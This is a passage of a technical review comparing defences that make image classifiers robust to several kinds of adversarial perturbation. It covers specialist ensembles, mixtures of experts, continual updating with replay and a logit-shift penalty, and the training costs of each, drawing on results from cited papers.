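The specialists do no better on the other datasets. On SVHN their worst-case accuracy is 29.30%, against 33.60% for MSD, and on TinyImageNet the two are within half a point. MNG also has a higher average robust accuracy than the specialists, 54.62% against 53.85% on SVHN and 37.76% against 37.19% on TinyImageNet. The specialists score higher on the trade-off measure, by 0.19 and 0.06 points, because they are more accurate on clean pictures. An operator who mostly receives clean pictures may reasonably prefer them for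 that accuracy, though it is not what motivated the design.

### Less storage, but more computation

Gong and colleagues report parameter counts rather than running times, and a model with fewer parameters can take longer to run. At four bytes per parameter, three full specialists take up about 283 megabytes and the generated ones about 19. The difference in size could matter on a phone or a camera.

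However, each picture still has to pass through three full-sized ResNet-50 classifiers before the system can compare their entropies. This takes about three times as much computation as running one general model, plus the computation needed to generate the weights. The operator can generate the weights once and keep them in working memory, but they then take up as much memory as three ordinary classifiers.

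Tripling the computation may still be acceptable, given that DiffPure took about 276 times as long as the classifier alone on an ImageNet picture. When there are few perturbation types, running every specialist takes much less computation than running a diffusion purifier like DiffPure.

### Choosing which specialist to trust

Deciding which specialist's answer to use is harder, because the attacker can try to influence the choice as well as the answers. Choosing the answer with the lowest entropy is risky, because an attack that increases a classifier's loss pushes it towards confident wrong answers, which have low entropy.

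Gong and colleagues added a fourth member, an undefended classifier, to the three specialists. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 82.28% to 90.18%, but average robust accuracy fell from 56.32% to 0.04%, even though the three specialists had not changed. The undefended classifier was probably so confident in its wrong answers that the system nearly always chose them.

A specialist can have the same weakness outside its own type. The generated l1 specialist, tested alone, keeps 0.02% accuracy under l-infinity changes, so an attacker limited to such changes can fool it on almost any picture. The attacker can then defeat the combined system by making this member more confident than the other two. Since the combined system kept 40.33% accuracy under l-infinity, either the l1 specialist usually has low confidence when fooled, or the attack did not concentrate on it. An attack aimed at that member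 alone would show which explanation is correct.

The selection rule also lowers accuracy somewhat without any such attack, evidently because low entropy is a poor indicator of which member is right. Used alone, the three generated specialists score 42.48%, 62.70% and 77.70% on their own attack types. In the combined system, these figures fall to 40.33%, 60.28% and 68.13%. On clean pictures, the combined system scores 82.28%, compared with 84.05% for its least accurate member.

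Averaging the three defenders' outputs avoids having to choose one. It improved clean accuracy and accuracy under each separate attack, with accuracy under the l-infinity attack rising to 42.63%. But the trade-off score fell to 54.63%, and since the other five numbers in the score went up, worst-case accuracy must have dropped from 40.78% to about 18% or lower. Averaging helps an attacker who can choose the attack type for each picture, apparently because one defender that is confidently wrong can outweigh two that are right but only moderately confident.

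### Voting among specialists

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, tried to make use of disagreement within an ensemble. Their specialists cover different image classes rather than different attacks, and none is trained on adversarial examples. The selection problem is the same as with one specialist per attack. A general classifier cannot select the specialists, because an attack that fools it would also make it select the wrong ones.

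They therefore use a vote. For each class, they split all the classes into two groups, those it is most often mistaken for under an FGSM attack and the rest, and train a specialist on each group. With ten classes, this gives up to 20 specialists, plus one generalist trained on everything. Ten specialists and the generalist cover each class. If all 11 predict that class, the system averages their outputs and answers with high confidence. Otherwise, it averages all 21. At most ten of them can then agree on a class, so the average confidence stays at about 48% or less, provided that the others give that class almost no probability. The system rejects any picture if its confidence is below 50%.

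On CIFAR-10, a ten-step attack with full access to the ensemble succeeded 34.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% against five ordinary networks and 93.9% against one. But the ensemble made more mistakes on clean pictures. It accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one on 21.25% of them, compared with 12.11% for the single network.

Those attacks were fairly weak. For a stronger test, Abbasi and colleagues ran the C&W attack on a second ensemble of the same design, then tested the first ensemble on the altered digits. It failed to reject 26 of the 100, some of which were distorted enough to mislead a person.

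An attacker with full knowledge can do better. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) had already defeated an earlier version of this ensemble by finding changes that made the generalist and every relevant specialist agree on the same wrong class. These changes had to be larger than those needed to fool a single classifier, but they were still small. The 2020 voting rule also accepts unanimous answers, so it does not remove this weakness. The 2017 paper also defeated two other combined defences. Combining models helps much less if they share weaknesses, and the paper found that changes made to fool one detector often fooled others.

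### Specialists that teach one general model

The selection problem disappears if the specialists are used only in training. Liu, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Adversarial Training*, trained three specialists and a generalist together, then tested the generalist alone. An operator would store and run only one network.

The generalist learns from the correct label and from the specialists' probabilities. A specialist might rate a picture 70% "cat" and 25% "dog", which contains more information than the label "cat". With M perturbation types, the simplest version minimises

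(1/M) Σₘ [ (1 − α) · C(h₀(xₘ), y) + α · KL(hₘ(x) ‖ h₀(xₘ)) ]

Here x is the clean picture, xₘ is the picture after an attack of type m, y is the label, h₀ is the generalist and hₘ is the specialist for type m. C measures error against the label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generalist's probabilities on the attacked picture are from the specialist's on the clean one. The specialist receives the clean picture because an attacked one might cause it to make errors. The number α sets the weight of the specialist's answer. The specialists have a similar loss, so they also learn from one another and from the generalist.

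Liu and colleagues tested the result on CIFAR-10 with ten attack algorithms, including C&W, DeepFool and some that do not use gradients. They used several of the algorithms under more than one norm and ran each from ten random starts. The table shows the percentage union accuracy over all these attacks.

| Training strategy | General model alone | General model taught by specialists |
|---|---|---|
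| "max" | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| "avg" | 40.6 | 45.9 |
| MSD | 47.0 | 47.7 |

The specialists add 13.1 points to the weakest strategy but only 0.7 to the strongest. The best model taught by specialists beats the best model trained without them by one point, a small gain for training four networks instead of one.

Some of the gain may have little to do with specialisation. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two networks against the same l-infinity attack and had them learn from each other. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 49.5% to 57.2%, although both networks had the same speciality. Under C&W, the gain was only about two percentage points.

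The taught generalist nevertheless did better than the specialists used for comparison, even on the attack type each specialist was trained on. With the "max" strategy, it scored 51.1% on l-infinity, 67.0% on l2 and 54.0% on l1, while the matching specialists scored 50.7%, 61.6% and 7.9%. Those specialists had trained without learning from other networks.

The l1 figure also casts doubt on Gong and colleagues' results, in which the l1 specialist scored 78.11% on its own type and provided most of the specialists' advantage on CIFAR-10. The two experiments used different networks, so the scores are not directly comparable. But Liu and colleagues' l1 attacks included two methods that do not follow gradients, and a specialist trained on PGD may resist PGD without resisting other l1 attacks. If so, the operator would need either a stronger training attack or another specialist.

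### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts trains the selection along with the specialists. It consists of several expert networks f₁, f₂, … and a router, a small network that gives each expert a weight aᵢ(x) for each input x. The output is

F(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

The router can spread the weight over all the experts or send each input to just one. If it sends each input to one expert, the compute needed per input stays close to that of a single model, however many experts there are.

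This makes correct routing essential. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) compares a mixture with a single dense model in a simplified statistical setting. The mixture can be more robust to random noise if the router always picks the right expert. But an attacker can make the router pick the wrong expert by adding a strong signal of the kind that belongs to that expert. The resulting error grows with the square of the signal's strength, and the dense model may then do better.

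Experts and a router provide little protection on their own. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, used no adversarial training and tested mixtures that label every pixel of a traffic scene, with one expert for city streets and one for highways. Ten steps of PGD reduced the best mixture's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, from 44.26% to 2.78%. The score for a plain average of the two experts fell from 34.23% to 1.28%.

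Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked the router and the experts separately. Their mixture for CIFAR-10 has four experts and sends each picture to one of them. With ordinary training, the experts were more vulnerable than the router. PGD reduced accuracy to 3.11% when it targeted the experts and to 54.67% when it targeted the router.

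Standard adversarial training of the whole mixture brought accuracy under PGD to only 53.74%, with sudden drops during training. The router sometimes sent an attacked picture to a different expert that was not yet robust. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore added a loss term that also trains the expert with the second-largest weight to give similar outputs for clean and attacked pictures. Accuracy under PGD rose to 69.09%.

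PGD may be a poor test of such a system, though. Against the ordinarily trained mixture, an attack on the whole system left 52.54% accuracy, while an attack aimed at the experts left 3.11%. Both attacks feed the altered picture to the entire system, so the first evidently missed changes that would have done more damage. One likely reason is that the system switches abruptly between experts, which gradients do not capture. Replacing the switch with a smooth average during the attack made little difference to the robust mixture, which kept 68.96% accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 54.36%.

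Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried combining this robust mixture with an ordinary one, giving the robust mixture 70% of the weight, to regain accuracy on clean pictures. The figures are per cent for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

| System | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack aimed at the ordinary half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixtures combined after training | 89.81 | 67.81 | 33.64 | 14.34 |
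| The same two, then trained jointly | 92.29 | 74.62 | 54.55 | 45.55 |

Like Gong and colleagues' system with the undefended member, the first system lets an attacker concentrate on its weak part. Joint training helps a great deal, but targeting the ordinary half still does more damage than attacking the whole system. All these results concern a single perturbation type, so they do not show that a mixture can handle several.

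*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) comes closer to one specialist per attack. Its system has nine experts: one trained on clean pictures, four on FGSM examples of varying strength and four on PGD examples with varying numbers of steps. A router gives every expert some weight, and a final round of training adjusts the experts and the router together. On CIFAR-10, the system scored 91.19% on clean pictures and 64.2% under 100-step PGD with three restarts. A single network trained on PGD scored 87.99% and 58.05%.

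Those six points of robustness require a lot of computation. Training took about 240 hours of graphics-processor time, and every picture has to pass through all nine experts, which takes about nine times as much computation as a single network. Dividing the experts by attack is also questionable, because FGSM and PGD both search the l-infinity set. Two single networks, one trained on each algorithm, scored almost the same under 50-step PGD, at 58.13% and 58.26%.

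The robustness figures are probably too high. An undefended ResNet-50 kept about 45% accuracy under PGD in this experiment, whereas Gong and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 kept 0% under l-infinity attack. One-step FGSM with a limit of 0.03 reduced the PGD-trained network to 41.46%, while 100 steps of PGD with a slightly larger limit left it at about 58%. A longer search within a larger limit should reduce accuracy further, so the PGD attack failed to find changes that would have fooled the network. Meymani and Razavi-Far list an "adaptive" version of PGD among their tests, but for a system with no randomness it amounts to ordinary PGD. They do not list AutoAttack.

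Other recent designs assign experts to different kinds of attack more directly. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) applies the idea to graphs, such as social networks, where a model classifies each node partly from its neighbours. It trains the experts to rely on different neighbours, so that tampering with some neighbours leaves at least one expert unaffected. The router learns to recognise the tampering pattern and send the node to an unaffected expert.

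*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) starts with two classifiers trained against different norms and finds a curve of intermediate weight settings that connects them. The experts are models taken from different points on this curve, which resist attacks in the two norms to different degrees. This reduces the computation needed to train and run specialists, because the developer does not have to train each expert from scratch and only one runs for each picture. However, the design's robustness still depends on a router that has to select the right expert while under attack.

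## The case for updating one model as new attacks appear

The designs described so far do not change after deployment, but attackers can keep inventing attacks for years. Dai, Xiang and colleagues think it unlikely that any single model will resist every present and future type of attack. They point out that the best defence on MultiRobustBench kept only 3.3% accuracy against the attack that damaged it most. They also think the usual test of robustness ends too early. In that test, the defender trains a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the error passes a set limit. They would judge a defence partly by what happens next, especially how soon the operator can repair the model.

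### A definition that includes time to recover

Their name for this goal is continual adaptive robustness. Write K(t) for the set of attacks the defender knows about at time t, and h_t for the model in use at that time. L(h, K) is one minus the union accuracy of model h over the attacks in K. The defender chooses a tolerated error for known attacks, δ_known, a larger one for new attacks, δ_unknown, and a time window for recovery, Δt. The defence succeeds if, at every time t,

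- L(h_t, K(t)) ≤ δ_unknown when a new attack joined K less than Δt ago, and
- L(h_t, K(t)) ≤ δ_known the rest of the time.

The error on unaltered pictures must also stay below a limit of its own throughout.

Suppose a company sets δ_known at 40%, δ_unknown at 70% and Δt at one day. If researchers publish a new attack at noon on Monday, the model is allowed to get up to 70% of attacked pictures wrong until noon on Tuesday. After that, the new attack counts as known, and the error must be back at 40% or less.

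The one-day deadline starts when the defender learns of the attack. While an attacker keeps a method secret, Dai, Xiang and colleagues require only that the error stay within δ_unknown. They also define a stricter goal, adversarial resilience, in which the deadline starts when the attacker acquires the method and the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive. The defender then has no correct labels or original pictures to train on, and perhaps very few examples. An attacker who knows that the model learns from incoming pictures can also send some meant to spoil the update. Continual adaptive robustness avoids these problems by assuming that the defender learns how the attack works and can run it on the training pictures. That is realistic when a research group publishes the attack or the company's own security team finds it.

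This definition lets us compare the different designs on the same scale. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that retraining a model from scratch on all known attacks whenever the list grows results in a long Δt. An operator who relies on one fixed universal defender spends no time on updates but must accept a high δ_known. As a compromise, Dai and colleagues propose training a model once and then fine-tuning it with a short extra round of training for each new attack.

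### Forgetting and replay

Their main experiment uses CIFAR-10 and four attack types. The defender initially knows only about l2 changes, then learns of StAdv, then l-infinity changes, and finally ReColor, the colour-changing attack of Laidlaw and Feizi. Initial training lasts 100 epochs and each update lasts 10.

The simplest way to update the model is to train it on the new attack alone. Doing this for StAdv raised accuracy against it from 2.08% to 54.5% but cut l2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.45%. The l-infinity update then cut StAdv accuracy to 11.17%, and the ReColor update cut it to 3.93%.

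Forgetting accounts for only part of the lost l2 accuracy, because the two attacks also conflict to some extent. When Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained new models on l2 and StAdv together, l2 accuracy was between 57.8% and 62.2%, depending on the method. Forgetting therefore explains perhaps 12 to 17 of the 24 points lost, and a better update might recover them.

The standard remedy is replay, which means training on the old attacks again during each update. The defender doesn't need to store attacked pictures, because the old attack algorithms can still generate new ones. The drawback is computing time, which depends on how many attacks the trainer runs on each picture.

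One version runs every known attack and trains on the most damaging result, as in Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy. Each update then takes longer than the one before. A cheaper version, which Croce and Hein devised for moving a model between norms, picks one attack for each batch of pictures. The probability of picking attack a is

error(a) / (sum of the errors for all known attacks)

where each error is a running average from recent batches. If the model currently gets 30% of pictures wrong under l2 and 60% under StAdv, the trainer uses l2 for a third of the batches and StAdv for the rest. It still generates only one attack per picture, however long the list becomes.

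The table shows union accuracy (%) over the attacks known at each stage, and the combined length of the three updates.

| Update method | After StAdv | After l-infinity | After ReColor | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 | 7.46 |
| One sampled attack per batch | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 | 7.01 |
| Every known attack | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 | 18.07 |

Sampled replay did not increase the total time and raised the final union accuracy from 2.49% to 29.44%. Running every known attack raised it by another 6.6 points, but the updates took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours. At that rate, an operator with many attacks to cover would lose much of the speed that makes updating attractive.

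### A penalty on how far an attack moves the outputs

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues add a penalty to both the initial training and the updates. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Write h(x) for the list of logits for picture x. The furthest that attack i can move them is

rᵢ(x) = max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

over all the altered pictures x′ that the attack permits. If an attack changes the scores for "cat" and "dog" from 5 and 2 to 4 and 3, it has moved them by √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The trainer minimises the usual loss on attacked pictures plus λ times the average of r, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

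The reason for the penalty is a theorem about the gap between a model's losses under two attacks. If L₁ and L₂ are those losses and L₁ is the larger, then with high probability

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of [r₁(x) + r₂(x)] + D

Here M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the logits, and D is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. Attack 1 moves the logits by at most r₁ and attack 2 by at most r₂, so the logits for the two attacked versions of a picture are at most r₁ + r₂ apart. Their losses can differ by at most M times that distance. The same bound applies to the gap between the loss on clean pictures and the loss when the attacker picks the worse of the two attacks. A model whose logits barely move under either attack must therefore do almost as well under both as it does on clean pictures.

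The theorem makes the penalty plausible but does not guarantee that it works. Training reduces r only for the attacks it uses, and r for an unknown attack may stay large. A small gap does not help either if both losses are high, as they would be for a model that gave every picture the same scores. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also note that the theorem is limited to comparing two attacks on one model. Forgetting is instead a difference between the models before and after the update.

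In the CIFAR-10 experiment, updating on StAdv alone cut l2 accuracy by 7.6 points with the penalty, rather than 24. The penalty also improved accuracy against attacks not yet used in training. After initial training on l2, it raised StAdv accuracy from 2.08% to 48.23% and l-infinity accuracy from 28.41% to 34.00%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 91.17% to 89.43%. The StAdv gain may be partly an artefact, because the StAdv test used a 20-step search, whereas the l2 and l-infinity tests used the full AutoAttack.

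### Hours and accuracy on CIFAR-10

Initial training with the penalty took 17.17 hours. The three updates, with sampled replay and the penalty, took 3.47, 2.87 and 3.35 hours, bringing the total to 26.86 hours. The table compares this model with models that Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained from scratch on all four attacks, and with the updated model that had no penalty but replayed every known attack. Accuracies are percentages.

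| Method | Hours | Union | Average | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, sampled replay and penalty | 26.86 | 34.92 | 58.85 | 87.62 |
| Updates, every known attack, no penalty | 26.75 | 36.02 | 57.71 | 83.64 |
| From scratch, worst attack per picture | 61.09 | 37.44 | 54.18 | 84.30 |
| From scratch, all attacks | 51.55 | 30.39 | 54.50 | 87.77 |
| From scratch, one sampled attack per batch | 13.15 | 30.76 | 54.27 | 86.32 |

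Updating with the penalty took less than half as long as the most robust method of training from scratch and came within 2.5 points of its union accuracy. It took twice as long as the quickest method of training from scratch, but its union accuracy was about four points higher. Replaying every known attack without the penalty took almost exactly the same total time as updating with it, and scored about a point higher on union accuracy but four points lower on clean pictures. Its updates took longer than those with the penalty because the trainer ran every known attack on each picture instead of just one. The penalty lengthened each sampled-replay update by 0.6 to 1.1 hours and increased initial training from 8.68 hours to 17.17.

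These hours are approximate. An appendix to the same paper gives 11.15 hours rather than 17.17 for the initial training with the penalty, which would lower the total to 20.84. The times for training from scratch count only the epochs up to the best one. This favours those methods, because an operator can't know in advance when to stop.

A single run from scratch is also possible only if the operator knows all four attacks at the start. An operator who learned of them one at a time would have to retrain from scratch after each new one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues estimate that this would take 44 hours in total, compared with roughly 17 for updating. In their conference slides, they describe each update as more than three times as fast as retraining. This matches the appendix, where training from scratch with one sampled attack per batch took 10.9 to 12.4 hours at each stage after the first.

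Under the definition, Δt could be about three and a half hours for this run, because its longest update took 3.47 hours. Union accuracy was about 15% over the three attacks known just before the l-infinity update, and 34.92% over all four at the end. The run would therefore meet the definition only if the defender set δ_unknown at about 85% and δ_known at about 65%. Recovery was quick, but the final model still misclassified nearly two thirds of the images when the attacker could choose any of the four attacks.

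### Other pictures and a different first attack

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images) and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). They also tried a second attack sequence, starting with l-infinity and ending with l2. The table shows union accuracy (%) over all four attacks for the models after their last update and for two of the models trained from scratch.

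| Pictures, first attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay and penalty | Every known attack | From scratch, sampled | From scratch, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 30.76 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 30.76 | 37.44 |
| ImageNette, l2 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 45.71 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, l-infinity | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 45.71 | 55.31 |
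| CIFAR-100, l2 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 14.57 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 13.60 | 19.15 |

On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, the best model trained from scratch beat every updated model. Updating compared worst on CIFAR-100 with l2 as the first attack. The initial training and three updates took 31.56 hours and reached 8.11%, while training from scratch on one sampled attack per batch took 22.87 hours and reached 14.57%. The last update took only 3.42 hours, so the operator would have had a new model sooner, but that model would have been of little use.

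The choice of first attack made more difference than the penalty. Starting with l-infinity raised union accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 3 to 14 points. One likely reason is that l-infinity is usually the hardest of the four attacks, so it limits union accuracy, and 100 epochs of training prepare a model for it better than a 10-epoch update does. With that start, the penalty added at most 1.4 points to sampled replay. On CIFAR-10, a model that started with l-infinity and then used sampled replay without the penalty reached 37.23% union accuracy in under 15 hours, nearly equal to the best result from scratch.

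An operator can choose which known attack to train on first, but not the order in which other people discover new ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues leave open how to make that choice. Longer updates also help, but they increase Δt. When the model trained on l2 attacks first, extending each update from 10 epochs to 25 raised the final union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.92% to 36.83% and lengthened the last update from 3.35 hours to 7.78.

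### One training attack against twelve

How much an operator needs updates depends on how well the initial model resists attacks it was not trained on. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on a single attack and tested them on twelve: the four already described and eight from a benchmark of unusual changes to images, including simulated snow, compression and kaleidoscope patterns.

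Without a penalty, the model trained on l2 attacks had a union accuracy of 0.10%, and the one trained on l-infinity attacks had 1.31%. The best result was 8.36%, for an l-infinity model with a less compute-intensive penalty, which measures how far random noise moves the logits rather than how far an attack does. This penalty also lowered the model's accuracy from 50.98% to 40.59% on l-infinity attacks and from 85.53% to 78.04% on clean pictures.

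The same model's average accuracy over the twelve attacks was much higher, at 51.63%, so it resisted many of them reasonably well. But an attacker who can switch between attacks would still succeed on more than nine pictures in ten. This supports expecting to repair a model after deployment, at least if it was trained on only one attack. It doesn't show that repairs would be enough, since no series of updates in these experiments covered more than four attacks.

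The noise penalty also suits only initial training. In tests on ImageNette with 144 pairs of first and new attacks, using it during the update lowered union accuracy for many pairs. The attack-based penalty usually raised union accuracy, by as much as 8.66 points when a model first trained against StAdv was updated to resist kaleidoscope patterns.

### Updating from a few examples

Other researchers have tried to update defences with less data. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) set four requirements: the model should remember earlier attacks, learn each new one from a few examples, use little memory, and stay accurate on both clean and attacked pictures. Performance levelled off as the number of attacks grew, and the paper suggests that the defence might stay effective once it has adapted to a diverse enough set. But Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues point out that the attacks were different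 algorithms searching for l-infinity changes. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would handle rotations or colour changes.

Short test sequences are another weakness. *SHIELD* (2025) criticises AIR, an earlier continual defence that replays artificially varied versions of its training data, for being tested on only two or three attacks in sequence.

In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also assume that the defender has only a few examples of each new attack. Their method stores a statistical description of the network's features for earlier attacked pictures, and draws artificial features from it for replay. It also pushes clean pictures away from the boundaries between classes, so that a small change is less likely to carry them across. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.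 The method suits a defender who has caught some attacked pictures but doesn't know how to make more.

### Adding a router for each new attack

An operator can also limit forgetting by adding new parts to a model and leaving most of the old ones alone. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, combine a mixture of experts with continual updates. They start from CLIP, a large network that matches pictures with text, and keep its weights fixed. The experts are small trainable additions to it. The update for a new attack works as follows:

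1. The trainer adds a router, which here is a single layer.
2. It trains the router and the experts on examples of the new attack.
3. It averages the new weights of the most active experts with their stored old weights, so that the experts keep part of what they learned before.
4. It trains a separate "sentinel" network to decide which router should handle each picture, because nobody labels the attack type once the system is in use.

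The sentinel has to distinguish new attacks from old ones without the old pictures. For each past attack, the system therefore stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the picture features, which take much less space than the pictures. It then generates artificial features with the same average and spread as the originals, using f = μ + Lz, where z is random noise and L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ.

The system updates by training 58,000 parameters, while its competitors train between 82 and 103 million. Its peak memory use in training is 19.4 gigabytes, compared with 22.5 to 32.5 for the competitors. On ImageNet, after training on FGSM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack and DeepFool in turn, it scored between 67% and 70% on all five attacks and 70.34% on clean images. The best competitor, which stores past examples for replay, scored between 56% and 60%.

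These accuracies are suspiciously high. In the DiffPure experiments, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers had less than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack with half the l-infinity limit. The baseline model of Wang, Wang and Qian classified 58.13% of the DeepFool pictures correctly but only 49.33% of the clean ones. An attack on that model should not make it more accurate, so they probably generated the pictures against some other network, which could explain the high accuracies. If so, the test shows that the system copes with familiar attacks on other models, but not whether it can withstand an attacker who targets the sentinel and the routers.

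The attacks are also less varied than they appear, because FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack all looked for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. A separate test with l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks in turn is more relevant to new types of attack. The system scored 58.33%, 42.75% and 38.21% on these, about 1.3 to 1.6 points ahead of the best competitor on each. The reported union accuracy equals the l1 accuracy for all seven methods compared, so it is probably the result for the worst single attack, and true union accuracy may be lower.

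A system that grows by adding specialists also gives an attacker more models to misroute pictures to. *Robust CurveMoE* uses a fixed list of norms, but its safeguard might also work in a growing system. The method admits a model as an expert only if the model's accuracy under its worst norm is within two percentage points of the best candidate's. An l1 specialist with no resistance to l-infinity attacks would fail this test, so an attacker could not steer pictures to it. In a continual system, the operator would have to repeat the test on every existing expert whenever a new attack appeared, and might find that none passed.

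## What each design costs to train, run and update

A fair comparison of the three designs should include the number of models, the work of re-testing every expert after each new attack, the computation for each query, and the damage an attacker can do before the operator can respond.

### A cost model

Take one operator over one year, and write

- N for the number of attack types known at the start, and a for the number of new types that appear during the year
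- T for the cost of training one model against one type, and k·T for the cost of training one model against every known type
- M for the average number of specialists in use over the year
- S for the cost of storing one model
- q for the cost of running one model on one query, and Q for the number of queries
- U for the cost of updating an existing model to resist one new type
- R for the cost of re-testing after a new attack
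- D for the number of days a new attack goes unanswered, and L for the loss on each of those days.

The year then costs:

- N specialists: N·T + M·(S + q·Q) + a·(T + R + D·L)
- One universal model, retrained for each new attack: k·T + S + q·Q + a·(k·T + R + D·L)
- One updated model: k·T + S + q·Q + a·(U + R + D·L)

R, D and L differ between designs, and k may grow as the list of attacks grows. The first formula assumes that every specialist runs on every query, as in Gong and colleagues' system. A router that picks one specialist cuts M·q·Q to about q·Q, but it may pick the wrong one. An operator who never retrains the universal model saves the second k·T, but D then lasts until the end of the year.

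S is usually small, even for several full specialists. For a diffusion purifier such as DiffPure, the term to watch is q.

The claim that a universal defender saves training comes down to k being well below N.

### Three attacks in one training run

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, measured k directly. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a small ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-28-10, and timed each method on one V100 GPU. For the ResNet-18, an epoch of training took 151 seconds against l-infinity changes, 153 against l2 and 195 against l1. Training all three specialists for one epoch each therefore takes 499 seconds.

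The table compares that with five ways of training one model against all three types. Times are in seconds per epoch, and accuracies are union accuracies in per cent. The "fine-tuned" column is for a ResNet-18 that was already robust to l-infinity changes and was then trained for three more epochs.

| Method | ResNet-18, time | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch | WideResNet, time | Trained from scratch |
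|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 499 | – | – | 2,799 | – |
| All three attacks ("avg") | 479 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 2,771 | 45.1 |
| Worst of three attacks ("max") | 466 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 2,479 | 47.4 |
| MSD | 306 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1,554 | 46.9 |
| One sampled attack per batch | 161 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 925 | 45.7 |
| E-AT | 160 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 921 | 46.4 |

Training a universal model on every attack takes almost as long as training a specialist for each one. The "avg" and "max" strategies take only 4% and 7% less time than three ResNet-18 specialists, because most of the time is spent generating attacks and both designs generate the same ones. In the notation above, k is close to N.

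The saving comes from generating fewer attacks. MSD tries a step of each type but computes only one gradient for all three, so training with it takes about twice as long as training against one type. Sampling one attack per batch brings k down to about 1, as does extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), Croce and Hein's own method.

Sampling reduces robustness only slightly. After fine-tuning, all five methods score between 40.6% and 42.6%, and E-AT's 42.2% is level with the best, given that it varied by 0.8 points between runs. The differences are larger when models are trained from scratch. The "max" strategy then beats E-AT by 1.6 points on the ResNet-18 and by one point on the WideResNet, but takes nearly three times the computation.

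### How E-AT leaves out one of the attacks

E-AT never trains on l2 changes. The changes an attacker may make form a region around the original image. In two dimensions, this region is a square under the l-infinity limit, a diamond under the l1 limit and a circle under the l2 limit. The diamond's points stick out past the sides of the square, leaving notches where the two outlines cross, and a circle that fits inside the combined shape can't extend past those notches.

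A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary. If that boundary touches neither the square (the l-infinity region) nor the diamond (the l1 region), it cannot cut into the notches between them either, so the classifier is safe throughout their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around both. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 for l-infinity and 12 for l1, the largest l2 ball that fits inside the two regions combined has a radius of about 0.22. The largest that fits inside the hull has a radius of about 0.62, which is more than the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

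This is only a rule of thumb for neural networks, because they are not linear, but it worked well on CIFAR-10. The E-AT model kept 66.4% accuracy under l2 attack, compared with 68.7% for the l2 specialist. Croce and Hein also found that the "max" strategy almost never selected l2 as the worst attack. On MNIST, where the hull covers an l2 radius of only about 1.7 but the test allowed 2, sampling all three attacks did better than E-AT (53.9% union accuracy against 50.6%). An operator therefore has to check the limits before dropping an attack. The argument also does not apply to rotations or colour changes.

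E-AT trains on either an l1 or an l-infinity attack in each batch. It chooses between them with the error-weighted rule that Dai and colleagues later used for replay, so it trains more often on whichever attack currently causes more errors.

### Fine-tuning for one to three epochs

Croce and Hein also showed that U can be small. Three epochs of E-AT raised the l-infinity ResNet-18's union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. At 160 seconds an epoch, that takes eight minutes, whereas training from scratch for 80 epochs takes about three and a half hours. Three epochs also raised the union accuracy of the largest network they tried, WideResNet-70-16, from 8.1% to 51.2%, but its accuracy under l-infinity attack alone fell by 11.3 points. Each epoch for that network took over 10,000 seconds with the extra training images they used, so the update took at least eight hours.

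Fine-tuning on ImageNet for a single epoch took about 13.5 hours. It raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained against l-infinity attacks from 0.0% to 21.7%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%.

E-AT has to start from a model that is already robust to at least one type of attack. Three epochs of E-AT on a normally trained ResNet-18 gave only 29.8% union accuracy and cut clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%.

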